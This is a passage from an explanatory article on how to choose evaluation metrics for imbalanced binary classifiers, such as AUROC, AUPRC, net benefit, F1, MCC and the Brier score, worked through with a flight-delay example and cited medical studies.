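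The theorem is stated for every possible ranking, but it can fail when precision rises further down the list. Suppose a bad model ranks ten on-time flights first, then two late flights, one on-time flight and one late flight. Moving the first late flight up one place raises the precision at that flight from 1/11 to 1/10, a gain of 0.009. Moving the last late flight up one place raises the precision there from 3/14 to 3/13, a gain of 0.016. The ordering holds whenever precision falls or stays level down the list, as it does for the six groups, so the exceptions matter little for a model that ranks reasonably well.

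McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC when nobody yet knows how a model will be used, because there is no reason to value one correction over another. They also recommend it when missing a positive case has very serious consequences, as in early cancer screening. A screening programme like this will use a low threshold, so reordering the top of the list won't change which patients it misses. AUPRC suits searches in which false positives are expensive and only the top candidates get attention, such as choosing molecules for laboratory tests.

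### Subgroups with different prevalence

Because AUPRC gives more weight to mistakes near the top of the list, it can also favor some groups of people over others. When positives are more common in one group, its members tend to have higher scores, so more of the mistakes near the top involve them. McDermott and colleagues proved this for an extreme case, in which the model is calibrated for the group with fewer positives and the prevalence in that group approaches zero. The correction that raises AUPRC most will then almost certainly be between two members of the other group.

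A simulation of this effect used two groups, in which 5% and 1% of cases were positive, and a model with a starting AUROC of about 0.85. One version repeatedly made whichever single correction most improved the chosen metric, either AUROC or AUPRC. The other generated 15 random reshufflings of the ranking at each step, moving cases by up to three places, and kept the best. Choosing by AUROC improved both groups about equally. Choosing by AUPRC favoured the group with more positives, and in the reshuffling version it made the ranking of the other group worse. Each group had only 100 or 200 members, so the one with fewer positives contained about one or two positive cases, and the simulation is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its likely size.

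The evidence from real data is weaker. McDermott and colleagues trained many models on four public datasets, using sex and race to define the groups, and tested whether models with a higher overall AUPRC also had a larger AUROC gap favouring the group with more positives. Results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalence. Where prevalence differed more, AUPRC was more closely associated with the gap than AUROC was. Across the eight combinations of dataset and attribute, this effect strengthened with the difference in prevalence (a rank correlation of 0.905). The pattern is clear, but eight points from four datasets can't establish how much harm choosing by AUPRC would do elsewhere.

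### Where the dispute stands

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, also prefer AUROC. They see no reason to call it misleading when positives are rare, since it is meant to measure how well a model separates the classes. They object that AUPRC mixes this with a judgement about usefulness, because it ignores true negatives, which matter to patients. But they add that no AUROC is high enough to show that a model is useful. For example, dividing every predicted probability by 100 would leave both AUROC and AUPRC unchanged, but doctors who relied on the new probabilities would never operate.

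Altman gives two reasons for choosing detectors by average precision. The first, that it is the more demanding measure under imbalance, is the reasoning McDermott and colleagues reject. The second, that a screening tool works at the top of the ranked list, holds up better. On the final test set, Altman's chosen system raised 3 false alarms among 6,699 negatives, so most of the ROC plot lay far outside its working range. But it also missed 6 of the 14 positives. A hospital that wanted to miss almost none would need a much lower threshold, and average precision would then emphasise the wrong part of the list.

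*Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification*, a 2026 paper on creating artificial training cases, aims to find as many positives as possible while keeping the share of flags that are false below a limit. It therefore uses an area based on the highest recall a model can reach within each limit. It rejects AUROC because AUROC puts no limit on that share, and AUPRC because AUPRC fixes the recall and then measures how many flags are false.

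### Average precision across datasets

Average precision can't be compared between datasets with different prevalence, because the same ranking ability produces different values. If the six groups keep their recalls and false positive rates while late flights become more or less common, the results are:

| Prevalence | AUROC | Average precision | Average precision / prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
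| 0.50 | 0.871 | 0.851 | 1.7 |
| 0.10 | 0.871 | 0.496 | 5.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.871 | 0.114 | 11.4 |

The last column, sometimes called lift, shows that dividing by the chance level doesn't solve the problem. Richardson and colleagues found the same in simulations with three classifiers and three class ratios. Subtracting the prevalence or rescaling the area to run from 0 to 1 didn't work either, because the effect of prevalence depends on the shape of each model's curve.

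*The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) uses lift to compare detectors of faulty tool calls, the requests that language models send to other software. Lift can't exceed one divided by the prevalence, so a detector's maximum score is 2 if the language model gets half its calls wrong and 10 if it gets a tenth wrong. The paper also reports AUROC, whose maximum doesn't depend on prevalence. Differences in prevalence also affect comparisons within one dataset, and *meval* (2025), a toolbox for analysing performance in subgroups of patients, warns against comparing AUPRC between subgroups where prevalence differs.

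Altman's heart-rhythm study shows how hard a drop in average precision can be to interpret. The share of positive recordings was 0.321% in its German collection and 0.160% in its Chinese one. Altman trained the strongest single detector on German recordings, and its AUROC was 0.994 on German recordings and 0.963 on Chinese ones. Average precision fell much further, from 0.693 to 0.445. Lift, which is average precision divided by the share of positives, rose from 216 to 278, which would suggest that the detector did better on the Chinese recordings.

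Altman attributes part of the fall to prevalence, estimating that halving the prevalence roughly halves precision at any recall. That is accurate only when precision is low. Halving the prevalence halves the number of true positives per false positive, so a precision of 0.693 would fall to about 0.53. If 0.693 is an average of higher and lower precisions, it would fall less. Prevalence alone therefore can't explain a fall to 0.445, and the detector probably ranked the Chinese recordings less well, as its lower AUROC also suggests. Some of the difference may be chance, since each collection has only about 70 positive cases.

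In the opposite direction, lift fell from 568 to 195, which implies that average precision fell from about 0.91 to 0.63. Prevalence doubled, which should have raised average precision, so the drop understates how much worse the ranking became.

### When the curves cross

Suppose two new models, A and B, each sort the 1,000 flights into three groups:

| | Late flights in the top 50 | Late flights in the top 400 | AUROC | Average precision |
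|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **40** | 70 | 0.736 | **0.403** |
| Model B | 25 | **90** | **0.808** | 0.281 |

Model B has the higher AUROC and model A the higher average precision. Their curves cross where each model flags 200 flights and finds about 53 delays, assuming each picks at random within its middle group. An airport that can respond to fewer than 200 alerts should choose model A, and one that will respond to more should choose model B. If the airport with 50 alerts chose by AUROC, it would find 15 fewer delays than with model A. If the airport with 400 alerts chose by average precision, it would find 20 fewer than with model B.

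In a real example from Altman's study, three types of model were trained on the same measurements. On a validation set, logistic regression had the highest AUROC (0.976) but the lowest average precision (0.164, compared with 0.407 for gradient boosting). It ranked most positive cases fairly high, but not at the very top. However, the validation set contained only 13 positive cases, and on a larger set logistic regression no longer had the highest AUROC.

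Richardson and colleagues advise against comparing whole AUROCs when the curves cross. If only low false positive rates matter, they suggest the area under that part of the ROC curve, which doesn't change with prevalence. Up to a false positive rate of 0.1, model A has an average recall of 0.41 and model B 0.27. Van Calster and colleagues object to partial areas because the acceptable false positive rate itself depends on prevalence and on the costs of errors. A limit of 0.1 allows 90 false alarms among these flights, but would allow nearly 100 if only 1% of the flights were late.

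The area under a curve is most useful early in development, when the threshold is still unknown and a model might serve several purposes. Plotting the curves shows whether the choice of area matters. If one curve is higher throughout, both areas favour the same model, but if the curves cross, the developer needs at least a rough idea of the working range. For example, *Hard Cases, Bad Labels* (2026) uses data from a gamma-ray telescope and reports recall at false positive rates of 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%, limits taken from the dataset's documentation. Similarly, an airport that expects to flag between 50 and 100 flights can compare the models over that range, where model A would find 40 to 44 delays and model B 25 to 34.

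## Choose the metric from the decision the forecast serves

How many flights an airport should flag depends on how its staff respond to a flag. They might move the flight to another gate or call in a standby crew, and either response wastes money if the flight is on time. If the airport can roughly estimate the costs of a wasted response and a missed delay, it can work out how many false alarms to accept for each extra delay it catches, and rank its models accordingly.

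### From costs to a threshold

Suppose an airport responds to each flag by calling in extra staff, which costs €500. An unexpected delay costs €5,000, and the extra staff prevent all of that loss. The four outcomes then cost:

| | Flight is late | Flight is on time |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | €500 | €500 |
| **Not flagged** | €5,000 | €0 |

A false alarm costs €500 more than leaving the same flight alone, and a missed delay costs €4,500 more than catching it. If a flight has a probability p of being late, flagging it saves 4,500 × p on average and wastes 500 × (1 − p). The saving is larger when p is above 0.10, so the airport should flag every flight whose probability of delay is at least 0.10. In general, the threshold is

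t = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed delay)

where each cost is the difference between the wrong decision and the right one for the same flight. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) reaches this threshold by finding the probability at which treating a patient and not treating them have equal expected utility. Pamova, Vasilev and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of a net benefit parameter in ROC curve decision thresholds*, write it as loss / (loss + profit), where the loss comes from treating a healthy person and the profit from treating a sick one.

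When the response costs the same whether or not the flight is late, the threshold is the cost of the response divided by the loss it prevents, here 500 / 5,000 = 0.1. Flores and colleagues trace this version to a 1922 paper by Ångström on weather warnings.

Only the preventable part of the loss counts toward the threshold. Extra staff can't prevent the part of a delay caused by a storm. If they saved only €2,000 of the €5,000, the threshold would rise to 500 / 2,000 = 0.25, and the airport should flag fewer flights even though delays cost as much as before.

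### Net benefit

Net benefit uses this threshold to weigh false alarms against detected delays:

net benefit = TP / n − (FP / n) × t / (1 − t)

Here n is the number of cases, and t / (1 − t) is the weight of a false alarm relative to a missed delay. At a threshold of 0.10 the weight is 1/9, so nine false alarms cancel out one detected delay. M5 finds 75 delays with 120 false alarms, so its net benefit per 1,000 flights is 75 − 120/9 = 61.7. This makes it as useful as a model that finds 61.7 delays with no false alarms.

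If the airport never responded, its 100 delays would cost €500,000. With M5, it pays €97,500 for 195 responses and €125,000 for 25 missed delays, a total of €222,500. M5 therefore saves €277,500, which equals 61.7 net delays at €4,500 each.

Net benefit also has a cutoff for marginal precision. If model A flags k more cases than model B with a marginal precision of m, it has mk more true positives and (1 − m)k more false positives. Its net benefit is higher if

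mk > (1 − m)k × t / (1 − t)

which simplifies to m > t. The model that flags more therefore wins when the share of its additional flags that are correct exceeds the threshold. Unlike the cutoffs for F1 and precision, this one stays the same whichever models the airport compares.

The table gives the net benefit per 1,000 flights for each of the six forecasters and for flagging every flight. M1 never flags a flight, so its net benefit is always zero.

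| | TP | FP | t = 0.05 | t = 0.10 | t = 0.25 | t = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of a false alarm | | | 1/19 | 1/9 | 1/3 | 1 |
| M1 (flag none) | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| M2 | 20 | 5 | 19.7 | 19.4 | 18.3 | 15.0 |
| M3 | 40 | 20 | 38.9 | 37.8 | 33.3 | **20.0** |
| M4 | 60 | 60 | 56.8 | 53.3 | **40.0** | 0.0 |
| M5 | 75 | 120 | 68.7 | **61.7** | 35.0 | −45.0 |
| M6 | 90 | 300 | **74.2** | 56.7 | −10.0 | −210.0 |
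| Flag all | 100 | 900 | 52.6 | 0.0 | −200.0 | −800.0 |

M6 is the best choice at a threshold of 0.05, M5 at 0.10, M4 at 0.25 and M3 at 0.50. The ranking at 0.50 matches the ranking by accuracy because that threshold weights false positives and false negatives equally. The ranking at 0.10 matches the ranking by balanced accuracy because 0.10 is also the prevalence.

The rows for flagging none and flagging all show whether a forecaster is worth using. At 0.05, M3 has a lower net benefit than flagging every flight, although it is the most accurate of the six. At 0.25, an airport would do better ignoring M6 than following it.

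An airport can use these results with only a rough estimate of its costs. If a missed delay costs between 4 and 12 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold should be between 0.077 and 0.20, and M5 is the best of the six models throughout that range.

Pamova and colleagues credit the first derivation of net benefit to Peirce in 1884, the year of Finley's tornado forecasts. Gilbert objected that Finley would have been more accurate if he had never forecast a tornado. But Finley's precision was 0.28, so by net benefit his forecasts were better than never forecasting a tornado for anyone who considered a missed tornado at least 2.6 times as bad as a false alarm.

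### Decision curves

A decision curve plots a model's net benefit against the threshold, with lines for flagging all cases and flagging none. Van Calster and colleagues draw one for ADNEX, which helps surgeons choose between advanced and conservative surgery by estimating the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Clinicians from several countries suggested thresholds from 5% to 40%. Throughout that range, ADNEX had a higher net benefit than giving everyone the same operation.

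At the usual 10% threshold, the model was only slightly better than giving every woman advanced surgery. Among 894 women, it flagged 414 of the 434 malignant tumours and 164 benign ones, for a net benefit of 0.443, compared with 0.428 for treating everyone. The difference is equivalent to about 1.4 more correctly treated cancers per 100 women, which is much less impressive than the model's AUROC of 0.91.

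A cost-based threshold works as intended only if the model's probabilities are calibrated. ADNEX underestimated the risk in these women, who had 23% more malignant tumours than it predicted. When Van Calster and colleagues instead searched for the threshold with the lowest total cost, using the same relative costs, they found it was 6%. An airport whose model similarly underestimates the risk of delay should recalibrate it before applying the threshold of 0.10, or the model will flag too few flights.

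Decision curves remain uncommon in some fields that could use them. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a 2026 review of machine learning in cardiac surgery, found that few studies included one. In a large comparison that included a decision curve, machine learning had only a modest advantage over the established risk score.

### When costs differ between flights

Net benefit weights every missed delay equally, but some delays do far more harm than others. Shelke and colleagues cite an earlier study in which passengers with cancelled flights or missed connections were delayed by an average of 457 minutes, and everyone else by 16. Failing to predict a delay that breaks forty connections may therefore do much more harm than failing to predict one that breaks none.

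Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers*, tested how much it matters that costs vary from customer to customer. They simulated predictions of which customers would leave a company and which borrowers would default, giving each customer a cost based on real billing or credit data. They then compared the true total cost with weighted accuracy, a metric that uses only average costs and ranks models in the same order as net benefit. The two measures agreed closely in almost all scenarios but diverged when a tiny group dominated the total, for example when 2% of customers or fewer brought in more than about 60% of revenue.

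The simulated predictions were random, so they were wrong about low-cost and high-cost customers alike. A real model might do worse on the flights that matter most, such as late-evening arrivals with many connecting passengers, and average costs would not show this.

An airport whose costs vary widely between flights can set a threshold for each flight instead. If a €500 response would save €10,000 on a flight full of connecting passengers and €1,000 on another flight, the thresholds are 0.05 and 0.50. The airport can then compare models by adding up the actual cost of their errors on each flight.

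### When staff can handle only K flights

Sometimes staff capacity sets the number of flags. If a team can prepare for only K flights, the evaluator ranks the flights by score and counts how many of the top K were late. Dividing this count by K gives precision at K, and dividing it by the total number of late flights gives recall at K. Whenever the number of flags is fixed, both metrics rank models in the same order as net benefit, so the choice between them only affects how the result is expressed.

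Precision and recall can't always reach 1 when the number of flagged flights is fixed at K. If 100 flights are late and K is 60, even a perfect forecaster has a recall of only 0.60. If K is 200, its precision is only 0.50. A reader needs to know K and the number of late flights to judge either figure.

The evaluator also has to apply the limit over the same period as the airport does. Suppose a team can handle 10 flights a day, and the test data cover a stormy day and a calm one. Taking the top 20 flights from both days together might select all 20 from the stormy day, twice what the team can handle. The evaluator should instead take the top 10 from each day and count the late flights among them.

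Staff with a capacity limit don't have to use every slot. Flores and colleagues point out that top-K metrics assume at least K cases are worth acting on. If M2 to M6 are one model at five thresholds, a team with 195 slots could follow M5 and respond to all 195 flights it flags. But if a response is worthwhile only when a flight's chance of being late is above 0.25, the last 75 flights don't qualify, because each has a 0.20 chance. The team should then stop at M4's 120 flights and leave the other 75 slots empty.

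### When the costs are uncertain

An airport may know only that its threshold should lie somewhere between 0.05 and 0.25. If one model has the highest net benefit throughout that range, the uncertainty doesn't affect the choice. Among the six forecasters, though, M6 leads at the bottom of the range, M5 in the middle and M4 at the top.

One solution is to average the cost of errors over the range. If a false alarm costs t and a missed delay costs 1 − t, the total cost is

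t × FP + (1 − t) × FN

For a fixed set of flags, the cost is linear in t, so its average over an evenly weighted range equals its value at the midpoint. At t = 0.15, the cost per 1,000 flights is 43.0 for M4, 39.3 for M5 and 53.5 for M6, so M5 is the best compromise.

If the forecasters are all one model that gives probabilities, the airport can choose the best set of flags after it learns the costs. Choosing among M4, M5 and M6 this way lowers the average cost to 38.4, which in this case is only slightly less than the average cost of committing to M5 at the start.

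The Brier score evaluates predicted probabilities directly. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a late flight and 0 for an on-time one. A forecast of 0.3 adds 0.49 to the sum if the flight is late and 0.09 if it isn't. Lower scores are better, and a perfect forecaster scores 0.

Giving every flight the prevalence p as its probability of being late produces a Brier score of p(1 − p), or 0.09 when 10% of flights are late. The model with six groups of flights scores 0.062. Its Brier skill score, one minus the ratio of its Brier score to the prevalence forecast's, is 0.32, so its error is about a third lower than that of the prevalence forecast.

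If users flag every case whose predicted probability is at or above their threshold, the Brier score is proportional to the average cost of their errors over all thresholds from 0 to 1, so it suits a forecast published for many users with different costs. Log loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, is a similar average that puts more weight on thresholds near 0 and 1.

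Most of this range may be irrelevant to a single airport. Half of it lies above 0.50, where a false alarm is worse than a missed delay. Flores and colleagues illustrate the problem by repeating a simulation from an earlier critique of the Brier score. A highly sensitive test had the second-worst Brier score of eight strategies, 0.41, but the highest net benefit at thresholds of 5% and 10%. A highly specific test had the best Brier score, 0.14, but was less useful at the 5% threshold than treating everyone.

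Their remedy is a Brier score limited to a chosen range. For the range from 0.05 to 0.25, the evaluator raises probabilities below 0.05 to 0.05, lowers those above 0.25 to 0.25, and calculates the Brier score as usual, then subtracts the score that perfect predictions would get after the same adjustment. The result is proportional to the average loss within the range, so it ignores differences that would never change a decision there.

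Flores and colleagues tested the method on models that predict breast cancer. Doctors disagree about how high a woman's risk should be before offering the preventive drug tamoxifen, and proposed thresholds run from 1.66% to 3%. A model trained to focus on the 2% threshold had the worst ordinary Brier score, at 0.0415 compared with 0.0263 for three others. When the score covered only the disputed range of thresholds, the same model had the best result, at 0.000545 compared with 0.000662. A hospital that chose by the ordinary score would have rejected the most useful model for this decision.

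### Which metrics researchers use

Flores and colleagues sort decisions by two questions. One is whether people can act on each case independently or have a fixed number of places to fill. The other is whether they know the threshold, or the number of places, when they choose a model.

| | Each case decided independently | Fixed number of places |
|---|---|---|
| **Threshold or number known** | Net benefit, or accuracy if both errors cost the same | Precision or recall at K |
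| **Threshold or number uncertain** | Brier score or log loss | AUROC or AUPRC |

They consider independent decisions with an uncertain threshold the most common case in practice. To see which metrics researchers use, they had a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, read 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Among papers with two-class classifiers, 55.8% reported accuracy at ICML, a general machine-learning conference, and 61.3% did at FAccT, which covers fairness and accountability. At CHIL, a health conference, 78.8% reported AUROC and 33.6% accuracy. Fewer than 15% of papers used the Brier score, log loss or a similar measure.

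The researchers checked only a few papers by hand but found the labels for accuracy, AUROC and AUPRC reliable. The survey is weaker evidence that the metrics didn't suit the decisions. A second language model classified most of the papers as concerning independent decisions, but the researchers left decision types out of their summary because that classification required more complex reasoning.

### Four cancer tests that F1 ranks badly

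Assel and Vickers (2025), in *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently*, examine what happens when F1 stands in for a cost-based metric. They imagine four tests for a cancer that 20% of patients have. Missing the cancer can be fatal, so doctors would accept 10 to 20 biopsies to find one case, which corresponds to a threshold between 5% and 10%. For 10,000 patients, the results are:

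| Test | Recall | Specificity | Biopsies | Cancers found | F1 | Net benefit, t = 0.05 | Net benefit, t = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | 0.60 | 0.90 | 2,000 | 1,200 | **0.600** | 0.1158 | 0.1111 |
| Sensitive | 0.90 | 0.60 | 5,000 | 1,800 | 0.514 | 0.1632 | 0.1444 |
| Highly sensitive | 0.95 | 0.50 | 5,900 | 1,900 | 0.481 | 0.1689 | 0.1456 |
| Extremely sensitive | 0.99 | 0.47 | 6,220 | 1,980 | 0.482 | **0.1757** | **0.1509** |
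| Biopsy everyone | 1.00 | 0.00 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 0.333 | 0.1579 | 0.1111 |

The specific test has the highest F1 of the four but the lowest net benefit at both thresholds. At the 10% threshold, it is no better than biopsying everyone, and at 5% it is worse. Assel and Vickers describe the F1 order as a complete reversal of the net benefit order, but the two most sensitive tests have almost the same F1, with the extremely sensitive one slightly ahead.

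Marginal precision explains the disagreement. The sensitive test needs 3,000 more biopsies than the specific test and finds 600 more cancers, a marginal precision of 0.20. That is well above the doctors' threshold of 0.10, but it would have to exceed 0.30, half the specific test's F1, for the sensitive test to have the higher F1. A cutoff of 0.30 is equivalent to a limit of 2.3 additional false alarms for each additional cancer, while the doctors would accept nine.

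The cutoff also rises with the F1 score. If a better test had an F1 of 0.80, the next test would need a marginal precision above 0.40 to beat it, so it could add fewer than 1.5 false alarms per additional cancer found. The cutoff would rise even if the harms of a biopsy and a missed cancer stayed the same.

Assel and Vickers define the correct order of the tests by the number of biopsies a doctor would accept per cancer found. Net benefit uses the same number to set its threshold, so it was bound to rank the tests correctly here. The example is good evidence against F1, but it can't show that doctors would name the right threshold in practice.

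### Can a different beta repair the ranking?

Few medical researchers seem to set β above 1, though that is the obvious response to this example. Assel and Vickers found 13,531 records for "F1 score" in PubMed, a database of medical papers, and 88 for "F2 score".

At 20% prevalence, F2 correctly ranks the extremely sensitive test first but wrongly places the sensitive test above the highly sensitive one. F3 gets the whole order right. At 12.5% prevalence, however, the extremely sensitive test needs 1,250 more biopsies than the sensitive test to find about 113 more cancers. That is about 11 biopsies per additional cancer, too many for a doctor whose limit is 10, but F3 still ranks the extremely sensitive test first.

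The formula for the β at which two models tie also gives the β that matches a threshold of t. With t in place of the marginal precision, it becomes

β² = recall × (1/t − 1/precision)

where recall and precision belong to the model that flags fewer. The right β therefore depends on that model's performance, and precision changes with prevalence. For comparisons with the sensitive test at a threshold of 10%, the matching β is 2.55 at a prevalence of 20%, 2.30 at 12.5% and 2.01 at 9%.

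At this threshold, no single β reproduces the net benefit order at all three prevalences. At 20% prevalence, β must exceed 2.37 to rank the highly sensitive test above the sensitive one, as net benefit does. At 9%, net benefit ranks the specific test first, which requires a β below 2.25.

Assel and Vickers conclude that nobody can choose β rationally in advance, although their own results show that a fixed β sometimes works. At a 10% threshold, F2 picks the same winner as net benefit at all three prevalences. At a 5% threshold, a β of 3.5 reproduces net benefit's full ranking at all three. But finding those values requires first working out which tests the costs favour, and F-beta is unnecessary once that is known.

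An airport that must report F-beta, perhaps because a competition requires it, can use the formula to choose β for its main comparison. If its threshold is 0.10 and it currently uses M4, the formula gives a β of about 2.2 for judging forecasters that flag more than M4 does. Rounding β up to 3 would lead the airport to the wrong forecaster, because F3 ranks M6 first and the airport should choose M5.

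### F1 as a general-purpose metric

The main argument for F1 is that it can be used without specifying how much worse one type of error is than the other. A researcher comparing methods on a public dataset may have no particular user in mind, and F1 at least penalises a model that finds few positives or raises many false alarms. It also leaves out correctly rejected negatives, which suits searches where the number of easy negatives is arbitrary.

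The second advantage holds over accuracy but not over net benefit. At a given threshold t, the ranking by net benefit depends only on TP − FP × t / (1 − t), because every model's result is divided by the same number of cases. Anyone who can compute F1 can therefore rank the same models by net benefit without counting true negatives.

The strongest objection to F1 is that it still weighs false positives against false negatives, but with a weight that depends on the models' scores instead of one that users could discuss. Van Calster and colleagues judged 32 performance measures by whether correct probabilities give the best expected score, and by whether the measure either describes statistical performance alone or accounts properly for the consequences of errors. F1 was the only measure that failed both criteria.

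A metric that fails the first criterion can lead a developer to reject an improvement. When Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated ADNEX, its probabilities became more accurate, but its F1, classification accuracy and MCC at the 10% threshold all fell.

F1 also can't show that a model is not worth using. In another example from Assel and Vickers, a cancer affects 0.1% of patients, and a test has a recall of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90. Their patient counts don't match these rates, so the counts here are recalculated, but the conclusion is the same. Among 10,000 people, the test would find 8 of the 10 cancers and raise 999 false alarms. At a threshold of 5%, its net benefit is 8 − 999/19, or about −45 per 10,000, so doctors should test nobody. F1 would still rank the test above testing nobody, because a strategy with no true positives can't score above zero.

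### MCC as a general-purpose metric

Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, recommend MCC for all two-class problems because it uses all four confusion matrix counts and is high only when a model does well on both classes. *ESR Essentials*, a 2025 set of recommendations from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, repeats these arguments and calls MCC more informative than F1 on imbalanced data.

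In their main example, 91 of 100 patients are sick. A model flags 90 of the sick patients and all nine healthy ones. Its accuracy is 0.90 and its F1 is 0.947, but its MCC of −0.03 correctly shows that the predictions are useless. Comparing the model with flagging everyone would have shown the same thing, since flagging everyone gives an accuracy of 0.91 and an F1 of 0.953, both slightly higher.

The case for MCC is weaker in their second example, where the choice is between usable models. They trained five classifiers to detect colon cancer from gene activity in 62 people, 40 of whom had the disease. Gradient boosting had the highest MCC (0.55), with a recall of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.69. A nearest-neighbour model, which classifies each person by the most similar people in the training data, had the highest F1 (0.87), with a recall of 0.92 and a specificity of 0.52. Chicco and Jurman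 prefer gradient boosting because it does reasonably well on both classes.

Whether that is the right choice depends on how much worse it is to miss a cancer than to raise a false alarm. At the dataset's prevalence, the nearest-neighbour model would raise about 1.3 more false alarms for each additional cancer it found. Most doctors would surely accept that for a serious cancer. The test sets contained only about a dozen people each, so the true difference between the models is uncertain. But even if the figures were exact, MCC would not rank the more sensitive model higher.

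The strongest objection to MCC as a general-purpose metric is that it rewards balanced performance whatever the errors cost. Lombardo and colleagues found that MCC tracked total cost well only when the cost ratio roughly mirrored the class ratio, as when positives are nine times rarer than negatives and missing one costs nine times as much as a false alarm. Rare events are often expensive to miss, but the two ratios need not match. MCC ranks M4 first among the six forecasters regardless of costs. For an airport with a threshold of 0.05, choosing M4 instead of M6 would lose the equivalent of 17 detected delays per 1,000 flights.

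Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, adds that a high MCC is less trustworthy than its supporters suggest when the reference labels contain mistakes. In simulations, label errors could raise or lower MCC substantially, and a classifier no better than a coin toss could appear to have a fairly high MCC. Label errors also distort other metrics, including recall and specificity. The problem is more serious for medical images, where experts can disagree on up to a quarter of cases, than for flights with recorded arrival times.

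MCC is still useful for detecting a model that neglects one class, particularly when neither class is the obvious positive one. It shouldn't be the basis for choosing between two working models when someone can estimate the costs of their errors.

### Matching the metric to the use

The table assigns a metric to each use of a forecast, along with what the evaluator has to settle before comparing models.

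| Use of the forecast | Metric | Settle first |
|---|---|---|
| Staff act on each flag separately, at known costs | Net benefit, compared with flagging all and none | The threshold implied by the costs |
| The same, but a false alarm costs as much as a missed delay | Accuracy | That the two costs really are equal |
| A few flights account for most of the cost | Total cost, added up flight by flight | The cost of each error on each flight |
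| Staff can handle K flights a day | Precision or recall among each day's top K | K, and the lowest probability worth acting on |
| Capacity is limited but not yet known | Recall over the plausible values of K | The smallest and largest K |
| One user knows the costs only roughly | Decision curve, or Brier score limited to a range | The lowest and highest plausible threshold |
| Many users have different costs | Brier score, or log loss if extreme costs are common | That the forecast gives probabilities |
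| A judge compares how often several language models misbehave | Balanced accuracy | That its error rates are similar for every model |
| A benchmark has no defined user or action | Precision and recall, with F1 only as a summary | The positive class |

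## Test whether a shortlist survives another metric and another sample

Before installing a model, an airport usually shortlists the best few for closer study, such as a trial on live flights, and drops the rest. This shortlist depends on the metric and on which flights happened to be in the test set. The airport has to decide which errors matter more if another metric would change the shortlist, and it needs more data if another sample would.

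### Shortlists from the same predictions

Suppose the airport rules out M1, which flags no flights, and keeps two of the other five forecasters. The five metrics produce three different shortlists, and the table gives the average scores of the two models in each shortlist.

| Best two by | Shortlist | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy or precision | M2, M3 | **0.92** | **0.73** | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
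| F1 | M4, M5 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.68 | **0.53** | 0.79 |
| Recall or balanced accuracy | M5, M6 | 0.77 | 0.31 | **0.83** | 0.44 | **0.80** |

The models on the recall shortlist average only 0.31 in precision, and those on the precision shortlist average only 0.30 in recall. The two shortlists have no model in common.

Once a model has been dropped from a shortlist, comparing the remaining models on a better metric can't bring it back. At a threshold of 0.10, M5 has the highest net benefit of the six forecasters. If the airport kept the two most precise models and then compared their net benefit, it would choose M3 and lose the equivalent of 24 detected delays per 1,000 flights. The shortlist therefore has to be based on the metric that matters for the decision, as does the final choice.

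The shortlists differ because the models flag such different numbers of flights, from 25 for M2 to 390 for M6.

### Top-k overlap and Kendall's tau

Top-k overlap is the number of models that two shortlists of length k have in common, divided by k. The F1 and recall shortlists share one of their two models, M5, so their overlap is 1/2. Some papers instead report the Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of shared models by the number of distinct models across both lists, here 1/3.

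The overlap between two shortlists should be compared with the overlap expected by chance. Two random shortlists of k models from a field of n share k²/n models on average, which is 0.8 models for shortlists of two from five. Some overlap is unavoidable when each shortlist is longer than half the field. For example, the top three by precision and the top three by recall share M4, even though the two metrics rank the five models in exactly opposite orders.

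Kendall's tau compares whole rankings. It takes every pair of models and checks whether the two metrics put them in the same order:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

It runs from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. Five models form ten pairs. F1 and balanced accuracy disagree about M4 and M5, M4 and M6, and M3 and M6, so their tau is (7 − 3) / 10 = 0.4. The other values are:

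| | Precision | F1 | Balanced accuracy | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy** | 0.8 | 0.0 | −0.6 | −0.8 |
| **Precision** | | −0.2 | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| **F1** | | | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| **Balanced accuracy** | | | | 0.8 |

Accuracy and precision mostly agree here, so testing a shortlist on both adds little to testing it on one. Gaudreault and Branco (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Performance Assessment for Imbalanced Classification*, studied how the choice of metric, class imbalance and noise affect the evaluation of two-class models, and they recommend using several fundamentally different metrics. One way to judge how different two metrics are is to compare their cutoffs for marginal precision. On these flights, the cutoff is 0.50 for accuracy and 0.10 for balanced accuracy, so that pair tests a shortlist more strictly than accuracy and precision do.

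Gaudreault and Branco also prefer MCC and a carefully interpolated AUPRC to similar metrics, and advise against F1 and the geometric mean of recall and specificity when labels are likely to contain errors. Label errors distorted MCC too in Foody's simulations, which is a reason to check the labels rather than rely on changing the metric.

### How often the winner changes

Mateo-Bernadó, Polapragada and colleagues (2026), in *TabBioMed*, measured how often changing the metric changes which model ranks best on real data. They tested 23 models on biomedical datasets, 48 of which had two classes. For each of these 48, they ranked the same trained models by AUROC and by four other metrics. They called a dataset imbalanced if one class was more than twice the size of the other.

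| AUROC compared with | Top model changed, all 48 | 25 balanced datasets | 23 imbalanced datasets | Median Spearman correlation | Median Jaccard, top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUPRC | 19 | 7 | 12 | 0.926 | 0.5 |
| Brier score | 26 | 10 | 16 | 0.674 | 0.2 |
| Log loss | 28 | 13 | 15 | 0.608 | 0.2 |
| Calibration error | 44 | 23 | 21 | 0.130 | 0.0 |

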